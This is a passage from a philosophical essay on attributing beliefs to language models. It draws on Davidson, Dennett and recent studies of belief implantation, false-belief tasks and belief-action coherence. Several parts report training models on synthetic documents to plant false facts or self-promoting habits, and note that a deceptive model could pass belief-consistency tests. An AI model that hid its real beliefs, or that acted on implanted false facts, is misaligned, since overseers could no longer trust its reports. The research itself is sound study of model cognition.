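Training can also change beliefs that have no sensible connection with the implanted ones. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents that mentioned invented companies and people and were meant to give the model unusual habits, such as promoting itself. Afterwards the model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation, the company in *Blade Runner*, 53%, up from 3%. The researchers suspect that the new training interfered with the model's earlier post-training. Holism concerns connections of content, so a change like this is not evidence for it, even though one piece of training affected many beliefs.

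This sort of damage can remove the shared background an interpreter needs to attribute the implanted belief. Nutter and colleagues found that putting a special tag at the start of each document, without training the model to produce the tag, roughly halved the model's credence in fictional characters and organisations. Slocum and colleagues used a similar tag. Anyone who implants a false fact should still check afterwards that the model agrees with them about ordinary matters.

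Together, the experiments support a modest holism. Implanted beliefs work best when training also supplies related beliefs, and they tend to be unstable when they contradict much of what the model already represents. But some beliefs seem to change with little effect on related ones, which is hard to reconcile with the view that every belief depends closely on all the others.

### The objection that agreement is cheap

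The most serious objection to the whole procedure is that the 18 neighbouring answers may not be evidence of belief. Language models are trained on text written by people who mostly agree about Australia, so a system that only reproduced the patterns in that text, without believing anything, would agree with us too. If agreement is equally likely with and without beliefs, each agreeing answer has a likelihood ratio of 1, and even a thousand of them would not be evidence that the system has beliefs.

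This is correct as far as it goes, and the worked example did not allow for it. All the explanations there assumed a subject with beliefs, so the ratio of 60,000 to 1 could not show that the model has any. Similarly, suppose a printed encyclopedia has one misprint, which gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The error appears every time someone opens the book, and the other articles agree with us about nearly everything, but nobody would say that the encyclopedia is mistaken about Australia in the way a person can be.

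The reply is that charity is necessary for attributing beliefs but was never meant to be sufficient. Davidson's interpreter assumes agreement to work out what a speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes. The interpreter doesn't first have to use that agreement to prove that there is a speaker. In the Sydney case, the 18 answers make it likely that "capital" means the seat of government, so *if* the model has a belief here, it is a false belief about which city that is. Without those answers, the interpreter could not say what the mistake was.

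The human origin of a model's answers also doesn't show that they fail to express beliefs. Most people who know that Canberra is Australia's capital learned it from a book or a teacher. They agree because they inherited the same information, and they still believe it. The only problem is that we can't use inherited agreement to tell whether a model believes what it says or just reproduces what believers write.

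To make that distinction, an interpreter needs cases where a belief and the human record lead to different answers, and implanted facts provide some. Few human bakers recommend 450°F for a cake, so a model that programs an oven to that temperature is not repeating common advice. It could still be repeating the synthetic documents, which state the temperature many times and spell out some of its consequences. Estimates several steps removed from anything in the documents are better evidence, since the model has to combine the false fact with what it learned elsewhere about ovens and budgets. The two kinds of evidence can disagree. In the experiment with paraphrased descriptions, the models gave the right direct answers but often failed to use the fact in other reasoning.

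Natural errors can also provide such cases. If the assistant believes that Sydney is Australia's capital, it should put a new embassy there, and its estimate of a diplomat's travel time from the airport to parliament should fit Sydney's roads. Little human text contains those mistakes, so we would have no particular reason to expect a system that merely echoed our writing to make them together. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test a more general version of this idea by checking whether a single degree of belief predicts a model's answers and choices across many prompts.

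## Ask whether the system must understand that it can be wrong

The sorting procedure can show that a model's answers fit a false belief about Australia's capital. But Davidson held that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false. If he was right, an interpreter must find out whether the model understands what a mistake is before attributing a false belief to it.

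### The dog at the wrong tree

Davidson worked out this condition while arguing about animals. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had described a dog chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, then swerves and climbs a maple instead. The dog doesn't see the cat swerve, so it paws at the oak and barks up at it. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and Malcolm thought they would almost certainly be right.

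In "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson raises the difficulty that Ludwig illustrates with Rover. The oak is the oldest tree in sight, but nothing the dog does could show whether it thinks of the tree that way. If holism is right, the dog would also need many general beliefs about trees, and it is hard to imagine how anyone could check for them. Davidson admits that such doubts show only that there probably can't be much thought without language.

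Davidson also admits that we successfully explain what dogs and frogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and that we have no practical alternative. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain one in the same way, by supposing that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson says this person could be justified and still be wrong, since the missile moves as it does only because its designers wanted to destroy aeroplanes. This reply works less well for a language model. Developers don't write a model's answers one by one, so an assistant may name Sydney as the capital of Australia even if none of its developers believed that.

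### From surprise to language

The thesis of "Thought and Talk" (1975) is that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets the speech of another. Davidson argues there that every kind of thought, even wondering about something, depends on beliefs. Combined with "Rational Animals", the argument runs as follows:

1. A creature with any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature with beliefs has the concept of belief.
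3. The concept of belief is the concept of a state that can be true or false, so a creature that has it also has the idea of a reality independent of its beliefs.
4. A creature can get that idea only by communicating in language.
5. So only creatures with language have propositional attitudes.

Davidson supports step 2 with the example of surprise. Suppose you believe there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find no coin. You stop believing the coin is there, but to be surprised you must also notice the contrast between your earlier belief and your current one. You then come to believe that the earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. In Davidson's view, a creature without beliefs could be startled but not surprised. He claims that having any belief requires having a stock of beliefs, and that any creature with such a stock can be surprised in this way.

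Language enters only at step 4. To understand someone's remark well enough to disagree with it, you must assume that you and the speaker are talking about one world, which may not be as either of you says. Communication is therefore one source of the contrast between true and false. Davidson could think of no other source, but he admits that he cannot prove there is none ("I confess I do not know how to show this"). He offers an analogy with triangulation instead. He puts "argument" in quotation marks when he applies it to his own reasoning, and later critics have also doubted that the reasoning amounts to an argument. *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002) calls Davidson's defence of the two main premises "overly compressed and unconvincing".

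Couto (2022), in *Can There Be Thought Without Words?*, suggests a milder reading, in which Davidson never meant to deny that animals think. Davidson's arguments would show only that we can never confirm that they do. On this reading, an interpreter needs evidence that a creature has the concept of belief, and a creature without language might have beliefs that nobody could identify.

### What "concept of belief" might mean

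The argument's best-known weakness is that its central phrase, "concept of belief", is vague. Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, distinguishes several possible meanings of the phrase and tests steps 2 and 4 against research on children and animals.

- **A full understanding of false belief.** Someone who has this can attribute to another person a picture of the world that differs from how the world is. Psychologists test for it by asking children what a misinformed person will think or do, and on the traditional view children succeed only at about four. But two-year-olds and three-year-olds say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they have beliefs, so step 2 is false. Some newer experiments, which don't require the child to speak, suggest that infants understand false belief much earlier. If so, the understanding doesn't depend on language,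 and step 4 is false.
- **A grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be.** In experiments by Karen Wynn, five-month-old infants watched a toy go behind a screen and then another toy join it. When the screen came down, they looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys also look longer when something violates their expectations. Roskies concludes that this grasp doesn't require language, which again makes step 4 false.
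- **An ability to attribute mental states to oneself or others.** Low-ranking chimpanzees approach food near a dominant male only when he can't see it, which suggests that they keep track of what he sees. Whether any animal attributes *beliefs* to others is less clear, and Roskies allows that this might require language. But Davidson gives no reason why a believer would need that ability.

Roskies suggests that the argument seems persuasive because readers change the meaning of "concept of belief" halfway through. Step 2 is plausible if having the concept means only grasping that appearances can mislead, and step 4 is plausible if it means fully understanding false belief. The argument is valid if the meaning stays the same throughout, but then it has a false premise. If the meaning changes, the premises may be true but the conclusion doesn't follow.

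Davidson could reply that Wynn's infants were startled, not surprised. Roskies answers that an infant who believes what it sees over what it expected already treats the expectation as something that can be wrong. That sets the standard very low. A satellite navigation program also replaces its estimate of a car's position when a new signal conflicts with it, and few people would say the program has any idea of error.

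Language models raise the same difficulty in pretraining. If a model gives the actual next token a probability of *p*, the training program computes a penalty of −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. Researchers call this penalty "surprisal". But the training program, not the model, compares the prediction with the text and adjusts the weights. The model doesn't have to represent its prediction as false, so surprisal is not surprise in Davidson's sense.

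Roskies's criticism is strongest against step 4, which matters least here because language models produce language all the time. Step 2 is the one that could exclude them. Roskies objects to the more demanding versions of step 2 on the grounds that a creature must be able to believe things before it can believe things about its beliefs. Davidson might answer that the two abilities arise together. Even so, nobody has shown that a believer needs more than a modest ability to distinguish how things are from how it has taken them to be, and an interpreter can test a model for that ability.

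### What would count as recognising a mistake

The coin example suggests a test. When you find your pocket empty, you might conclude that the coin was never there or that it has just fallen out. Either way you stop believing that it is in your pocket, but your earlier belief was false only if the coin was never there.

In conversation B, a user told the assistant, falsely, that Australia had moved its capital to Sydney, and the assistant later answered "Sydney". An interpreter could make copies of the conversation and add one of two official notices to each. One notice says that the move never happened, and the other says that the government did move to Sydney but returned to Canberra this morning. The assistant should now answer "Canberra" in both cases, so that answer shows only that it has taken in the notice. The interpreter should then ask about a letter that the assistant addressed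 to the parliament in Sydney last week. The address was wrong all along if the move never happened, but right at the time if the government has only just returned. An assistant that apologises for the address in both cases hasn't distinguished a mistake from a change in the world.

The letter also tests whether the assistant retracts the right things. After learning that the move never happened, the assistant should withdraw whatever depended on the move, such as a hotel booking near the supposed parliament, and keep what didn't, such as its estimate of Sydney's population. Withdrawing too much or too little would be an equally bad sign.

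*Unprompted correction* is better evidence than correction on request, because a model that says "You're right, I apologise" whenever a user objects may apologise even when it was right. Researchers could place 100 true and 100 false statements in the assistant's earlier turns, then set tasks that depend on those statements without questioning any of them. Correcting 60 of the false statements and 5 of the true ones would show sensitivity to error, whereas correcting 60 and 55 would look like a habit of apologising. But the assistant never believed the planted statements, so this tests whether it can recognise a false sentence, not whether it can recognise that one of its own beliefs is false. A better test would use false facts implanted by training. A model trained to accept that cakes bake at 450°F has used that figure consistently, and an interpreter could give it a series of reports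 about burnt cakes and see whether it starts to doubt the temperature.

Another kind of evidence is *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and accuracy. If a model gives 90% confidence for each of 100 answers, about 90 should be right. But calibration alone shows little. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. Model A gives 70% confidence every time. Model B gives 90% confidence on 60 questions, of which it gets 54 right, and 40% on the other 40, of which it gets 16 right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's confidence ratings show which of its answers are likely to be wrong. B therefore has a better *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Its score is 0.15 and A's is 0.21, where lower is better.

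Even B's record could come from learning which kinds of question are hard, as a weather program learns which conditions are hard to forecast. Doubt is more convincing when it affects what the system does. For example, an agent should look up an address before posting a letter if it is only 40% sure of it, but doesn't need to if it is 99% sure.

### Separating what is true from what someone thinks

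A system that understands error should also recognise that other people can be wrong. In an example from Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), a user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10%, but ChatGPT explains that the idea is a myth.

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested this in a study for *Nature Machine Intelligence* (2025). They collected 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, half true and half altered to make them false (Dolan, *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, 2025). They used these to build KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and put the questions to 24 language models. In one task, a user says "I believe that" followed by one of the sentences, then asks whether they believe it. GPT-4o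 confirmed 98.2% of the true beliefs but only 64.4% of the false ones. DeepSeek R1's rate fell from over 90% to 14.4%. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6% less likely.

The study's other results are evidence that these models understand that people can have false beliefs. The newer models correctly attributed false beliefs 95% of the time when the believer was a third person, such as Mary, and 62.6% of the time when the believer was the user. A model without the concept of false belief should have done badly in both cases.

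*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) gives a more likely explanation: the models answer a different question. Nguyen and Salim gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models, including several from the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family, and varied the verb. For "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on true claims than on false ones. The gap was 50 points for "I vaguely remember", but for "I seriously doubt" the models did 14 points better on false claims. Much of the written reasoning shows what went wrong. When a user "supposed" that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to free the Holy Land from Buddhist rule, Gemma 3 12B corrected the pope and the religion and answered "No".

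Nguyen and Salim then added a reminder that the task was to answer a question about the user's stated belief, not to check facts. For "believe" and three similar verbs, average accuracy on false claims rose from 48.3% to 80.7%. When they instead told the models to check facts first, accuracy fell to 37.2%. Without the reminder, Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97% of false beliefs and Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B only 33%. The reminder raised Qwen's rate to 96%.

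These figures suggest that most of the models can separate a belief from a fact but often don't. They are not conclusive, because the right answer to every question in this task is "Yes", and the reminder may have worked partly by making the models more likely to agree. Nguyen and Salim moved "Yes" to different places in the list of options, which rules out a tendency to pick the first option but not a tendency to agree. A better test would include questions with the answer "No", such as asking the model whether a user who believes that Sydney is the capital believes that Canberra is. Nguyen and Salim also tested no closed models, so the results don't show how the strongest systems of 2026 would do.

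Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, which tested what persuades models. They gave 18 open models about 66,000 false statements, phrased in 19 ways, and checked whether each model then accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" was among the least persuasive phrasings, and "Remember that London is the capital of France" was among the most. So the models treat a report of someone's belief as weaker evidence than an assertion, as they should. But talking to them as if they were small children was also unusually persuasive, even though it has no bearing on whether a claim is true.

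### Words for error, and something for them to describe

Davidson's condition puts dogs and language models in opposite positions. Malcolm's dog runs, paws and barks in a way that makes sense if it is wrong about the cat, but it has no words to say that it was wrong. A language model can explain the difference between a false belief and a lie and apologise fluently for an error, but philosophers dispute whether it has any beliefs at all.

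Davidson holds that a creature gets the idea of objective truth by *understanding* another's speech. He therefore can't use a model's words alone to settle whether it has that idea, because whether the model understands anything is part of what the interpreter is trying to find out. In "Rational Animals" he declined to say whether their origin is the only thing that prevents computers from being rational.

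The two cases also require different evidence. An infant's longer look is informative partly because the infant has never read a description of surprise. A model's training data includes many corrections and apologies, so "I was wrong" is weak evidence that the model has noticed a mistake. Its next action is more informative, for example if it cancels a booking that nobody asked it to check.

An interpreter can attribute beliefs to a system that doesn't understand that it can be wrong. *Animals, thoughts and concepts* rejects the claim that belief requires the concept of belief, and defends the view that animals can have simple thoughts. On a similar view of AI, a model could fail every test above and still believe, falsely, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. But the interpreter would then have no good reason to treat the model's "I'm not sure" as an expression of doubt.

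## Test whether one belief predicts many answers and choices

If a model's "I'm not sure" expresses doubt, an interpreter should be able to use that doubt to predict the model's other answers and choices. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease. It should recommend screening if it is instructed to do so whenever the probability is above 10%, but not if the threshold is 50%. On Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version of interpretivism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires allow its actions to be "predicted sufficiently well" if we assume it is rational. Their definition doesn't set a threshold for "sufficiently well".

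Smolin and Wilder quote this definition and turn it into a measurement. They treat a model's degree of belief as a *latent variable*, a quantity that an observer can't see directly but can estimate from its effects, as an examiner estimates a student's ability from answers to many questions. A *latent belief* is a degree of belief inferred this way from many outputs. If the outputs do reflect one degree of belief, an observer who infers it from some of them should be able to predict the others.

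### Sixteen prompts about each case

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains:

- Medicine: given a patient's age, weight, medical history and other details, does the patient have chronic kidney disease?
- A social game: given the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, is a certain player one?
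- Social science: given the materials of a survey experiment, was the average response higher in condition A than in condition B?

Each domain had 500 cases, and each model answered 16 prompts about every case. Three prompts asked how probable the answer "yes" was: as a number, as a range, and on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other thirteen asked for a decision. One of these simply asked, for example, whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve also fixed how confident the model had to be before acting, using four levels of confidence and three framings. At the 20% level, the kidney prompts amounted to this:

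- Threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Costs: failing to screen someone who has the disease is four times as bad as screening someone who doesn't.
- Bet: accepting gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

All three require the same decision. If *z* is the degree of belief that the patient has the disease, the bet gains 4*z* − (1 − *z*) points on average, which is positive only when *z* is above 0.20. In general, if the bet offers a gain of *r* points for each point at risk, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder set *r* at 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%.

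### From a degree of belief to a choice

The *log-odds* of a probability *p*, written logit(*p*), is ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. It is 0 when *p* is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it. For decisions with an instructed threshold, Smolin and Wilder use this equation:

log-odds of acting = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

Here *z* is the latent belief and τ is the instructed threshold. The parameter α measures the model's general readiness to act, and β measures how sharply its choices depend on the gap between belief and threshold. When α is 0, a model whose belief equals the threshold acts half the time.

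Suppose a model has *z* = 0.30, α = 0 and β = 4, and the threshold is 0.20. The odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, for the belief and 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, for the threshold. Their ratio is about 1.71. Raising that to the power β gives the odds of acting, about 8.6 to 1, or a probability of 0.90. The table shows the results for the other thresholds and for β = 1.

| Instructed threshold | Chance of acting, β = 4 | Chance of acting, β = 1 |
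|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.10 | above 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | above 0.99 | 0.89 |

For any fixed belief, the chance of acting must rise as the threshold falls. Screening a patient at a threshold of one third but refusing to screen the same patient at 10% would therefore be evidence against a single belief. With α = 0 and β = 4, the probability of that pair of choices is at most about 1 in 450 for any value of *z*. Sampling could produce one such reversal by chance, but not regular reversals.

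A uniform shift is less serious. Suppose α is −2 whenever the prompt describes a bet. At an instructed threshold of 20%, the model would then be as likely to accept as to decline only when its belief reached about 29%. It would be too cautious about bets, but its willingness to bet would still rise and fall with the same belief. A mismatch between how the model's answers and bets rank the cases would undermine the attribution. For instance, the model might give one patient a 10% chance of disease and another 60%, then bet on the first and not the second.

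### How well the predictions worked

Smolin and Wilder fitted their equations to four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. In the main analysis, they fitted a separate α and β to each decision prompt and left out the instructed threshold. For each test case, they inferred the latent belief from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions. They then did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from the decisions.

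Two scores measure how accurate the predictions are. The *concordance index* is the share of pairs of cases that the prediction puts in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *R²* is the share of the variation between cases that the prediction accounts for, so always predicting the average answer to that prompt scores 0. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² was between 60% and 90%. Less capable models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general ability.

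A harder test uses the equation with τ and the same α and β for every framing. The observer fits the equation to two framings and predicts decisions in the third, or fits it to two domains and predicts decisions in the third. The observer still needs some answers about a new case to infer *z*, but has no examples of how the model behaves in the held-out framing or domain. For the most capable models, concordance on these yes-or-no decisions stayed close to 1, and R² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate than those of the separately fitted equations.

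Finding out what a strong model believes may not require all 16 prompts. Smolin and Wilder predicted each answer in two ways, from the model's numerical probability alone and from all its other answers, and compared how far each method's concordance exceeded the 0.5 expected from guessing. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90 and the numerical probability alone gave 0.87, the probability would provide 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive power. The actual share was over 90% for the best models. Weak models' stated probabilities summarized their latent beliefs considerably less well.

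The strongest models also acted at roughly the confidence thresholds in their instructions. Weaker models often required more confidence when the same decision was framed as a bet. Smolin and Wilder do not call this irrational, since a cautious agent might reasonably treat bets differently. In terms of the equation, the weaker models seem to have one belief but several values of α.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether two numbers per case predicted the answers better than one, which would have been a reason to doubt that a single belief was responsible. They tried this in all 27 combinations of model and domain and found no detectable improvement. A weakness of the data is that they kept only cases in which a model gave a readable answer to all 16 prompts. This kept nearly every case for most models, but it excluded 37% of Llama 3.1 70B's Werewolf games, where its answers may have been less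 coherent than the rest.

### How much of the belief forms during reasoning

Current models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and sampling makes that reasoning differ from run to run. A model might therefore form different beliefs about the same patient in different runs. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder gave Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 thirty cases from each domain. For each case, they sampled five passages of reasoning that stopped before a final number, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. This produced 750 answers per model in each domain.

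Answers that followed the same passage of reasoning resembled each other more than answers that followed different passages. The shared reasoning explained about half of the variance in a model's answers to a given case. If those answers had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, holding the reasoning fixed would reduce it to about 7.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder collected all 16 answers after each of 20 passages per case. Answers given after one passage helped predict answers given after another, so runs of the same model tend to have similar beliefs. But evidence from the same passage generally predicted better, sometimes much better. An interpreter attributing beliefs to the weights should therefore average over many runs, while one attributing beliefs to a particular conversation should ask the questions in copies of that conversation.

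The result also suggests that a model forms part of its belief about a patient while answering, rather than just looking it up, as a doctor does when opening the file of a patient they have never thought about before.

### Studies that found incoherence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found a much weaker connection between belief and action. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They elicited each model's confidence, then showed the model a market price and told it to bet according to its own estimate. A model that gives an event a probability of 70% should bet on it when the market gives 45%. No model, in any condition, bet in line with its own confidence more than 79% of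 the time, and the GPT models usually bet on the wrong side. GPT-4o and both Gemini models could do the task, since they bet perfectly when the event was a fair coin landing heads.

A rational change of mind on seeing the price wouldn't explain these results. Someone who moves from 70% towards a market price of 45% should bet less, but still on the same side. Variation between runs could explain some of the results, because the betting prompt told the model to make a new estimate. But if that estimate were pure noise, we would expect the bets to match the model's stated confidence about half the time. A model that usually bets against its stated confidence must have some systematic tendency, such as favouring one side of the market whatever the price.

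Two other experiments gave milder results. In the first, Pal and colleagues gave models a search tool for trivia questions. Most models used it somewhat more often when they were less confident, but some pairings of model and confidence measure showed no relation. In the second, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o mostly defended the answers it was confident in and gave up the others, scoring 0.84 for consistency on a scale from −1 to 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.44, no better than much smaller models, so general ability does not guarantee this consistency.

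Pal and colleagues suggest that the models may have no fixed confidence that guides what they do, or that the usual measures may fail to capture it, and they think both explanations are partly right. One of their comparisons supports the second. Confidence stated in words and confidence estimated from 100 sampled answers were about equally well calibrated, but average consistency with behaviour was 0.36 for stated confidence and 0.61 for the estimate from samples. If the choice of measure makes that much difference, a mismatch between one measure and one action is weak evidence that the model has no belief. Smolin and Wilder reduce this problem by inferring the belief from many answers at once.

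A model can also express uncertainty and fail to act on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence helped predict whether they were right, but that they kept answering when the penalty for error made declining the better choice. This weakens the sorting procedure's test with penalties for wrong answers, because a model may answer even when it would give a low probability of being right if asked.

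Other studies test only whether a model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Suppose a model estimates that 20% of patients like this one have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 30% of people without it. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of disease after a positive test is (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 43%. If the model's estimate is 60%, its four numbers are inconsistent. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured such inconsistencies for several ways of having a model take in evidence. Some ways produced nearly exact Bayesian updates, while with others the model seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb.

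Surprisingly, the rules of thumb often worked better. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is faulty. In the example, 60% might be close to the truth, and the error would then be in what the model says about the test. An interpreter could then attribute the 60% belief to the model and treat its answers about the test as less settled, especially if its decisions fit the 60% figure.

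It also matters whether the questions are asked in the same conversation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that probabilities elicited in different conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1. Within a single dialogue, stronger models were mostly coherent. This fits the branching experiment, since separate conversations can contain separate reasoning. Alternatively, a model that can see its earlier answers may adjust later ones to match. That would show a grasp of the rules, but not that the first answer expressed a stable belief.

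### Checking a stated belief without knowing what the model wants

A bet reveals a belief only if the model wants to win, and it is hard to give a language model a real reason to care about points. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, avoid assuming any particular set of preferences. They show that if a roughly rational agent really holds the belief it states, two things must be true:

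- *Sufficiency*: once we know the stated belief, the agent's action gives us no further information about the truth.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stated probability rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are better if the statement is true.

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only 40 of them. If 24 of those 40 have the disease, and only 6 of the other 60 do, the overall rate is 30%, which matches the model's estimate. But the diagnoses separate higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, even though the model gave them all the same probability. Yamin and colleagues say that such agents "know more than they say". Monotonicity is also necessary, because a model that stated random probabilities and acted at random would pass the test of sufficiency.

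The researchers tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed a strict statistical test of sufficiency, though by different amounts. Adding the model's decision to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama, but only about 5% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, choices clearly shifted in the right direction as the stated probability rose, and only Llama on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

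Sufficiency can fail even if the model isn't hiding anything. Yamin and colleagues elicited the probability and the decision in separate contexts. If the model reasoned differently in each, the probability and the decision were two imperfect readings of one belief, and two readings usually predict the truth better than one. Smolin and Wilder's results support this interpretation. When they accounted for the belief inferred from all 16 outputs, capable models' decisions added little information about the truth, with an average violation below 5% on their measure.

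Yamin and colleagues describe passing both tests as "closer to failing to falsify the belief report" than to proving it, and add that a sufficiently sophisticated deceiver could pass. They also found that models' decisions could fit their stated beliefs even when their probabilities did not fit each other. An interpreter should therefore test the two kinds of coherence separately.

### People are incoherent too

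Breaking the rules of probability does not rule out having beliefs, since people break them too. In a problem devised by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 of them to a gamble with the same average result. When told instead that 400 people will certainly die under the same programme, most choose the gamble. Nobody concludes that these people have no belief about how many would survive. The wording changes their choice, much as the word "bet" changed the choices of the weaker models.

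People's probability judgments also conflict with each other in regular ways. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* finds that language models make similar errors. When models are asked about the same event repeatedly, their answers vary most at middling probabilities, much as people's do. This is a reason not to hold models to a standard that people fail. But the resemblance alone is weak evidence of belief, because models learn from text written by people with these biases.

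A fairer comparison would apply the same measurement to people and models. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) comes closer to this by describing both with the same four latent variables. Step-by-step reasoning made the models more like people in how they accumulated evidence and turned beliefs into choices, but they still gathered information differently from people. Smolin and Wilder did not give their 16 prompts to people, so nobody yet knows whether a concordance of 0.9 is better or worse than a typical doctor's.

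Davidson's principle of coherence requires a subject to be *largely* consistent, so it allows for framing effects and bad arithmetic. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study seem to meet that standard on these tasks. The weakest come much closer to failing it, because attributing a belief to them barely helps an observer predict what they will do.

### Thermostats, calculators and real patterns

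A thermostat would do extremely well on this kind of test. Its state depends on the gap between the room's temperature and the dial setting, just as the model's choice depends on the gap between *z* and τ, so one number, the room's temperature, predicts what it does at every setting. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* discusses Dennett's example of a thermostat that closes a switch because it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees and wants it to be at 65. A simple risk calculator matches the experiment even more closely. It could compute 0.30 from a patient's age and blood pressure, compare the result with any threshold, and score almost perfectly on the kidney prompts.

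The chatbot ELIZA would fail this test. Its behavior fits the description "It wants to know more about the person typing", but it cannot give a probability or weigh a bet. The test therefore excludes some systems that loosely fit a description of beliefs or desires, but a high score alone does not distinguish a system that has beliefs from one that only calculates.

One response is to accept that calculators have very simple beliefs. This follows from what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call *pure* interpretivism, the view that a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it. *Supplemented* interpretivism adds a further condition. Dennett's condition is that attributing beliefs must explain the system better than its physics or design does. A calculator fails this condition because its formula explains everything it does, and does so more simply than beliefs would. Nobody has a comparably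 short formula for a language model's answers.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a *unity condition*, under which we should attribute beliefs and desires only if no single mechanism explains exactly the same range of behaviour. One mechanism explains everything the thermostat does. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many cues, and we have no reason to expect a chemical explanation that covers all of its food-seeking and nothing else. A language model looks more like the animal. Next-token prediction produces all 16 answers about a patient, but also the model's poems and code. Unlike the poems, the 16 answers all fit a certain estimate of the patient's risk.

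Dennett argues that such estimates pick out a real pattern, in reply to the charge that they exist only in the eye of the observer. According to *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), data contain a real pattern if there is a shorter way to describe them than a complete list of the items, even if nobody has found it yet. The website Geometry Matters illustrates this with six 65-kilobyte images of a checkerboard with increasing random noise. The clean image compresses to 1 kilobyte, the next to 19, and the noisiest not at all, so the presence of a pattern is a matter of degree.

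The same reasoning applies to the twelve decisions with instructed thresholds. Twelve yes-or-no answers have 4,096 possible combinations. A model that acted on a single belief and followed its instructions exactly could produce only five of them: it would act at no threshold, only at 5%, at 10% and below, at 20% and below, or at all four. Recording which of the five occurred takes about 2.3 bits instead of 12. Real models are noisier, so the reduction is smaller, but a high R² means that much of it remains.

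An observer with enough freedom in interpreting a system can find a pattern in anything. Smolin and Wilder point out that a single number can encode any behaviour if the rules for decoding it are complicated enough. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) offers a stricter criterion than Dennett's, under which a system really has a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation. The equation with τ does well by this standard because it uses the same α and β for all twelve decisions. Yamin and colleagues impose a similar limit by requiring an agent's preferences to stay the same for every patient. Without that limit, we could explain any set of choices by supposing that the agent just liked screening those patients.

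### Would any good predictor do?

Accuracy on familiar prompts is relatively weak evidence that a model has beliefs, because an ordinary machine-learning program trained on thousands of the model's screening decisions could predict the next one without any mention of belief. A sceptic might therefore say that Smolin and Wilder have built a good statistical predictor and labelled one of its variables "belief". But a program trained only on screening decisions would have no basis for predicting the model's bets about werewolves. The hypothesis that the model has a degree of belief and follows the stated odds does provide a basis, and its predictions about those bets were accurate for the strongest models.

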